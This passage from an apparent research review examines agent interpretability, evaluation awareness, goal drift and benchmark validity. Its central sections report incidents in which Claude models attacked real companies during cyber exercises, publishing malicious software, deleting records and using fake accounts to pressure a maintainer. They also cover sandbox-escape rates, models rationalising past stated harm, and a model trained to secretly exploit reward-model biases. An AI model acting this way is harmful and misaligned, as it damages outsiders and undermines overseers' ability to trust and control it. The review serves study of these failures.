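Silva and colleagues call the period over which prediction works the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps. They interpret it as a sign that the agent anticipates programs it has not yet written. A simpler possible explanation is that the code often stays the same over those 25 steps, since the agents made a median of only two edits per run. A probe that reads only the current state would then predict the future fairly well. Testing the probes only where a later edit changes the result would show whether the agent looks ahead.

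Some of the signal may also come from differences between tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used this dataset for the probes that, early in a run, could barely distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task, but the activations identified the repository almost perfectly. When the researchers pooled all tasks, a predictor given only how long the run had been going beat the best probe, though it too was at chance within a task. The study of Laguna was large enough to detect a score of about 0.55, so it could have missed only a weak signal.

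In a separate set of runs by weaker Llama agents, predictions based on the agents' visible behaviour improved from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, as expected if failures build up during a run.

Other evidence suggests that models do not look far ahead by default. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether linear probes could predict which token would appear later in ordinary text. In all three models, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. This result does not contradict Silva and colleagues, because predicting an exact token is harder than predicting whether code will pass its tests. But it does mean that researchers have to demonstrate planning separately for each kind of task.

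### Finding the decisive step

Aghzal and colleagues propose several remedies, including SAEs trained on agent runs and methods that track when an agent stops exploring and settles on a plan. The most basic remedy is a benchmark in which researchers know what triggered each failure. In their experiment, they had no record of which input the agent relied on, so they could not check whether an explanation was correct. Toy environments could help because researchers can plant a misleading fact at step 2 and see whether a method finds it.

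Researchers can narrow the search by using the text to locate the important step before looking inside the model. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's action back to earlier parts of its run by measuring how the action's probability changes as the run unfolds. In the battery example, the probability of ordering the wrong battery should jump after step 2. Researchers could then apply patching or probes to that step alone. This would work less well for failures that build up in small increments.

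Goal drift is one failure that can build up over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted further in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure. The researchers found evidence that the agents became more likely to continue patterns in their own history as it grew.

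*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer agents in a simulated stock-trading job where the goal was to maximise profits. The agents mostly resisted direct pressure to abandon this goal. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

Both studies measured behaviour, not activations, but the second study's design offers a way around the missing baseline. A researcher could give the same model the same current situation with two different histories, one in which the agent kept to its goal and one in which it drifted, and compare the activations at that step. The histories would differ in many words, so the comparison would be less controlled than changing one word in a short prompt, but the current task and environment would stay fixed. The researcher could also replace the faithful history piece by piece with the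 drifted one to find how much drift changes the agent's choice.

Interventions may help agents before researchers can fully explain their failures. TACT, a method by Sui and colleagues, steers coding agents when their activations suggest that they are overthinking or acting too hastily. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports that two versions of TACT improved results on realistic coding benchmarks by 2% to 7%. These modest gains are evidence that changing activations can help an agent through a long task on real code.

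The conference paper *Position* goes further and argues that studying the model alone will never be enough, because another part of the system may be responsible for an agent's failure. It proposes lightweight, continuous monitoring of whole runs, with detailed analysis only after the monitoring detects an incident. This would also make it easier to search for the cause, because investigators would start from a recorded run that they could replay and edit one step at a time.

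## What internal readings showed when agents acted on real systems

In 2026, Anthropic investigated several recorded runs in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during what their instructions described as an exercise. Its researchers examined the models' activations as well as their written reasoning. These runs are much closer to deployment than a text maze is, because the models' actions affected outsiders. But the models had reason to think they were in a test, which can change what happens inside a model.

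### When a model suspects a test

A model could behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, as people did in the dictator games when they knew someone was watching. Researchers can look for this evaluation awareness in the activations even when the model never mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA, which turns activations into text descriptions. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description for at least one token referred to a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

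On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted as showing awareness of a test. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and in under 1% from ordinary use of Claude.ai. Silva and colleagues recorded their coding agents on the same benchmark. If other models recognise the benchmark as a test, as Opus 4.6 does, some of what researchers learn from it may describe a state that is rare in real work.

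Real coding sessions, however, are a better comparison for a coding benchmark than ordinary chats. In a sample of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected when they tried to change that belief. On six evaluations, steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering it away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

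These checks support comparisons between settings, but not the percentages themselves. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the NLA showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning, apparently because 50 random tokens rarely included the passage where the model stated its suspicion.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for transfer only if it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often in tests when researchers steered it away from this awareness. Newer models show this awareness more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

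Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter definition. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model decided whether the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge found this link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the model would behave worse in real use, or by how much.

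### Exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse. The more common worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

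Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after making its own target unreachable and trying unsuccessfully to abandon the task.

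The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. The sample is tiny and consists entirely of cyberattack exercises, which Anthropic considers very different from ordinary use.

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what Claude said it believed. Internal readings could help because they don't depend on the model's own account.

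### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Anthropic first showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and took no view on 27%.

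The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to give an answer and the original model did not. But even when the original gave an answer, it classified fewer than 2% of the outputs as real. A stronger objection is that the original had been told it had no internet access, so the comparison can't separate reasonable doubt from bias.

Other tests make bias a more likely explanation. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said yes about 88% of the time. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when it was told its answer would stay private (27%, compared with 13%).

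Anthropic then edited the record to make the environment look more real and let the model continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, this edit raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of those continuations, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

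Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time after the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions created a kind of momentum. Such momentum would have little time to build in a toy task that ends after a few moves.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools, one of them an NLA, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text questioned the simulation. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA description referred to a real one.

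The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Anthropic used it to look for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", although the text contained no such words. Readings for these words were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in matched control sentences.

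Both results are consistent with a model that privately doubted what it was writing, but they also have more benign explanations. The control rate is about 70% of the other rate, so most elevated uncertainty words are probably unrelated to doubts about the simulation. A model may also represent uncertainty whenever it draws an inference, even one it sincerely accepts.

The NLA result lacks a comparable control, because Anthropic does not report how often the same signal appears when Mythos 5 works in a simulated environment. If "this is real" also appeared in 19% of its actions there, the 44 cases would mean very little. Anthropic later ran the model in simulated versions of the exercise, so it has suitable transcripts for this comparison.

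The judgement that the tool outputs were real might also have come from the NLA. The half that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that an activation doesn't contain. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool outputs real, so the NLA might have reached the same conclusion after picking up some details of those outputs from an activation, even if the original model never had.

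Anthropic found another possible sign of insincerity in the model's answers to questions about its actions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But as Anthropic points out, these answers did argue for continuing, so the descriptions may just be accurate summaries of the text.

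It therefore calls the internal results only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. It gives more weight to the written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For Mythos 5, the activation readings mostly matched suspicions that the behavioural tests had already raised.

### Different models went wrong for different reasons

The unreleased research model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Anthropic found no internal sign that the model believed otherwise during this reasoning. This is mildly reassuring about the interpretability tools, because it means they don't show hidden doubts in every run.

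The NLA found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which this model wrote that it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This is a useful control, but it doesn't rule out that the NLA may only have been describing the model's argument for continuing, which answers that stop don't contain.

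Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

| Model | How it described the systems it attacked | What stopped it in edited reruns | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A clear statement that the system was on the public internet | Weak signs of unstated doubt |
| Research model | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Weak signs of rationalisation |
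| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note that access was forbidden | None reported |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested | None reported |

Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against it. The model did so in about 69% of the original reruns and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero.

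A detector for the belief "this is only a simulation" might have flagged Mythos 5, but it would have missed Opus 4.7, which did not hold that belief. A failure predictor built on one of these models could therefore miss another's failures, even in exercises from the same supplier.

Reading the models' reasoning had limits too. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, to flag only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This simple change gave a much clearer warning than any of the activation readings. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the research model, whose actions looked harmless to the monitor without the passages in which the model acknowledged the damage.

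### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to measure how often such behaviour occurs, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises. In the version closest to the originals, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Severe harm occurred in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1.

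These figures have a serious confound. In every severely harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake, which was correct in the simulation. In the original incident, the same conclusion was wrong, and real companies were harmed as a result. A high score in the simulation could therefore come from a model that reasons its way to convenient conclusions, or from one that correctly recognises that nobody can get hurt. Real behaviour could be better or worse than the score suggests.

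The simulation also included an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

A second scenario asked models to do ordinary coding and data work that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. The models ranked quite differently:

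| Model | Severely harmful action in the cyber exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Across these eight models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.2, which becomes slightly negative without Mythos 5. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the two tests measure different actions. Still, a model's score in one simulated scenario did little to predict its score in the other, which is a reason to be careful about using either to predict real incidents.

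Anthropic partly avoided the confound by giving newer models the transcripts of the real incidents and asking for the next step, so the evidence they saw came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to continue, Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself declined in about 23% of reruns. But at a similar point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always continued. These reruns covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they don't show what the newer models would have done from the beginning.

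Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed any of this because none included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, but the lack of a relevant test was the more basic problem here.

In a related case in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during AISI's own cyber tests and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The tests deliberately allowed internet access. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

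AISI's researchers then repeated the evaluation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows the setting is simulated.

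The simulated replication supports Anthropic's behavioural findings but does not check its activation readings. The two organisations also disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as improved training and models recognising that they were being tested. The replication can't settle which is right, because either would lower the rate of harmful actions.

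The evaluation group METR could provide a more direct check, because Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it does not independently test the readings from the incidents.

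### Whether readings help to predict behaviour

An account of why a model did something should help people predict what it would do if the situation changed. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, then convincing it otherwise should have stopped it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, turned this idea into a large test of interpretability tools, using a system called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

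1. A target model answers a set of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Another model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator proposes causes and tests them. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model kept making the same coding mistake. The investigator suspected that misleading parameter names were responsible. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake, which the investigator could test by running the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues call these behaviours "in the wild" because nobody had planted them in the model, but the prompts came from researchers, not necessarily from real users.

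They then gave an AI predictor a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query the target model's activations five times with an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these predictors did better than one that had only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after considerable effort to help the predictors use the tools well.

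The tools did help in some cases. For the coding mistake, the NLA described the model as generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But in other cases the readings missed what mattered or misled the predictor, which offset these gains. The readings usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they almost never described one as causing the other.

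This is the best direct evidence on whether activation readings improve on a simpler method, though it covers a narrow question. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors or odd choices in stories, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Investigators also often want to know what a model believed, which they cannot establish by editing prompts alone.

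Claims about what a model believed usually imply a prediction about how it would have acted with a different belief. Saying that a model thought an action was legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have taken the action had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

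In the Mythos 5 investigation, the NLA indicated that the model had unstated doubts about the simulation. Even if the NLA was right, that alone would not show whether the doubts affected the model's actions. Anthropic learned more when it edited the evidence and saw the model's stated doubts rise sharply while its actions barely changed.

### An audit in which NLAs helped

NLAs did much better in an artificial audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, to have a hidden motive. They trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

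Auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to suggest chocolate and then found this described in the NLA's output as a known bias of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not train the NLA on the fictional study, but it began as a copy of the trained model and so already contained some information about the study.

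An improvement from under 3% to 12–15% is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. When it was trained on a later layer, its output often mentioned individual biases but not the general idea that connected them. Auditors who could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, did well without an NLA and gained nothing from one. An NLA helped auditors who had access to all the training data, because they mostly searched the later stages.

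For CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools because each had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models, but none helped with behaviours that nobody had planted. This suggests that findings may not transfer, but the tasks also differed. The auditor had to find a hidden idea that the model had learned from distinctive documents, and an NLA can name such an idea. The CHIVE predictor had to judge what caused what, and most of the relevant information was already in the transcript. So it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the artificial model and how much from the task.

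NLAs have also helped diagnose at least one problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data, a check that did not rely on the NLA, and found such examples.

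That kind of investigation is harder on a long agent run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The research model used five times that many tokens to decide whether the internet was real. Investigators must therefore choose which parts of a run to read, usually based on the model's text and actions, and may miss a belief that doesn't show up in either.

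## How well agent benchmarks predict real work

Researchers usually study an agent's failures on benchmarks, where they know which runs failed. Finding the internal cause of those failures helps the people who deploy the agent only if it also fails at work for the same reason. For example, if an agent mostly fails a benchmark by running out of steps but mostly fails at work by misreading what customers want, explaining why it runs out of steps would not help those customers.

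Behaviour is only indirect evidence about mechanisms, though. On larger levels, the Sokoban network kept its planning mechanism but stopped solving the puzzles, so behaviour can change while the mechanism stays in place. Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. For example, two agents may submit the same bug fix when one worked it out and the other remembered it from training.

An agent's success rate, its rank among other agents, and the types of failure it makes could each carry over from a benchmark to real work. If the success rate carries over, an agent that solves 80% of the benchmark would also complete about 80% of its work. The ranking can carry over even if all the agents do much worse at work. The types of failure matter most for interpretability, because researchers explain particular failures rather than scores.

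### Tests that reject correct code

Silva and colleagues trained probes on runs from SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if hidden tests show that the issue is gone and nothing else has broken.

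OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first is that many tests reject correct code. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmers fixed all three together.

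The second reason is that models were trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some problems or fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's ID number.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* gives a score of 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that covers all 500 problems, Fable 5 failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the original fixes.

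Faulty tests also distort the evidence on failure prediction. Suppose 20 of every 100 recorded failures are correct fixes. A probe that identified correct code perfectly would score those 20 as highly as the passing runs, so its AUROC would be only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

A model that has memorised a fix doesn't have to diagnose the bug, so researchers looking for a debugging mechanism might find one for recall instead. Recall probably doesn't explain the results of Silva and colleagues, because one of their probes did even better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where OpenAI found much less memorisation.

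### One model's success rates

Fable 5's scores fall steeply as the work and the grading change:

| Benchmark | Work | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing issues in Python projects | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software problems | 80% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | Changes to software projects | 29.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in many fields | 15.8% |

In FrontierCode 2.0, the current version of its benchmark, the coding company Cognition grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the project. Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on an earlier version of the test, so the difference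 between the two scores does not measure progress.

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark first appeared, and that figure has since risen to 15.8%. Some of the rise may come from upgrades the researchers made to the software around the models.

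These benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. But the scores do show that a success rate on one benchmark is a poor estimate of success on other work. Reweighting the results of coding benchmarks can't correct the estimate, because they contain no architecture or video projects.

The ranking of the two Claude models was more consistent across benchmarks. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on both FrontierCode Diamond (29.3% against 13.4%) and the Remote Labor Index (15.8% against 8.3%). This was an easy case, since one model was clearly stronger.

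### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether rankings also hold among models of similar ability. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has given models tasks from its own staff's work.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt per task, with no human help.

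Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would use for an employee, and the score is the share of those criteria that the work met. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that 65% of the tasks were done well enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work that scored 65%. The easier criteria may also account for much of the score.

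A second set of results followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The next table sets this beside the October results, with the index score for Fable 5.2 from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

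| Round | Model | Benchmark index | Score on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October, the model with the higher index score was no better at Epoch's work. In November, two models with similar index scores performed very differently on it. The index was therefore little help in choosing among the leading models for this work. Larger differences in benchmark scores do seem to predict differences in real work, since open-weight models trailed on Epoch's cybersecurity benchmarks and also struggled with its work, even on well-defined tasks.

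Chance could account for part of the 17-point gap. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 5 or 30 points. The tasks also come from one small organisation.

Epoch's choice of tasks lowers the scores too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them understates how much of the job models can do.

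Rankings also depend on the kind of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits Epoch's index by subject and finds GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but finds it weak at software engineering. A company that chooses a model by its overall ranking can therefore choose the wrong one for its work.

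### A grid that changes under the agent

Benchmarks and jobs differ in many ways at once, which complicates comparisons between them. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) instead added some of the difficulties of real work to a small game in which an agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, unlike the agent in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, which were fully visible.

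Up to 20% of what the agent sees is wrong, and up to 10% of its moves fail at random. Hazards spread across the grid. Conditions change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent somewhere else. At step 100, the agent's actions become less reliable or use more energy. Some tiles follow a rule that the agent has to discover by trying them. The agent can spend energy to see further or reveal hidden cells, but its moves fail more often when its energy is low.

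Five models each played 50 games on each size of grid:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable and that a weaker model can beat a stronger one when its strategy suits the conditions. The table gives only limited support for this. With 50 games each, two models need to differ by nearly 20 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Among the four stronger models, only GPT-5 mini's poor result on the 8 × 8 grid falls that far behind. Qwen3 was clearly worse on every grid, which again suggests that large differences between models are more stable than small ones.

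The researchers also tested one difficulty at a time, at different strengths. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the grid moved it every 10 steps, and moderate noise seemed to help two of the models. But each win rate comes from only five games. An agent that really wins 60% of the time would win two or fewer of five games about 32% of the time, and all five about 8% of the time. The differences between settings may therefore mean very little.

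The agents' strategies are more informative. GPT-5 mini used more of its early moves to look around, and its successful games took the fewest steps. Qwen3 looked around little and mostly tried out tiles. Neither habit can be seen in a fully visible maze. An explanation of how an agent internally processes such a maze would also leave out the decision to look, which may cause many of the agent's failures when the map is incomplete.

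Even this game omits much of what makes work difficult. It has one clear goal, seven actions and no interaction with people. The change at step 100 also came too late to affect many successful games, since each of the four stronger models took between 23 and 85 steps on average to win.

### Completing a task and knowing the place

An agent can complete a task without learning much about its surroundings, or learn a lot and still fail. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task2Quiz, a test designed to measure task success and knowledge of the surroundings separately. It uses 30 text games with 3 to 20 rooms each. The agent first carries out tasks that take it through as much of each game as possible. It then answers questions, 1,967 in all, about where objects are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked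 or open.

These are the results for agents that kept their full history:

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that the model completing the most tasks answered the fewest quiz questions correctly, and the model completing the fewest tasks answered the most. They conclude that task success is a poor guide to understanding. They also found that GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz scores changed much less.

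The comparison between models has a weakness, however, because an agent that never saw the evidence for an answer is marked correct for saying it cannot know. For example, on a quiz about 100 facts, an agent that explored everything has to remember all 100. An agent that got stuck at the first locked door might have seen only 40, and it can get the other 60 questions right just by answering that it cannot know. Qwen3-32B failed most of its tasks, so it may have had an easier quiz. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions for which all of them saw the evidence.

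Agents did best on questions about where objects were, which they could often answer from a single observation. They did much worse on questions about whether something was locked, which they could learn only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues think this is mainly because agents explore too little, since they tend to finish the task in as few steps as they can.

A probe that finds a mug's location in a household game tests something that agents learn easily. A coding agent may depend more on facts it has to check, such as whether a function still works on an empty file. If the agent never checks, its activations may contain no answer for a probe to find. However, the quiz measures only agents' answers, and Sobotka and colleagues found that activations can contain information missing from a model's output.

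### Whether agents fail in the same ways

Less evidence exists on how agents fail, because most benchmarks record only whether they fail. Epoch's graders did examine how. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a graph too crowded to read. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

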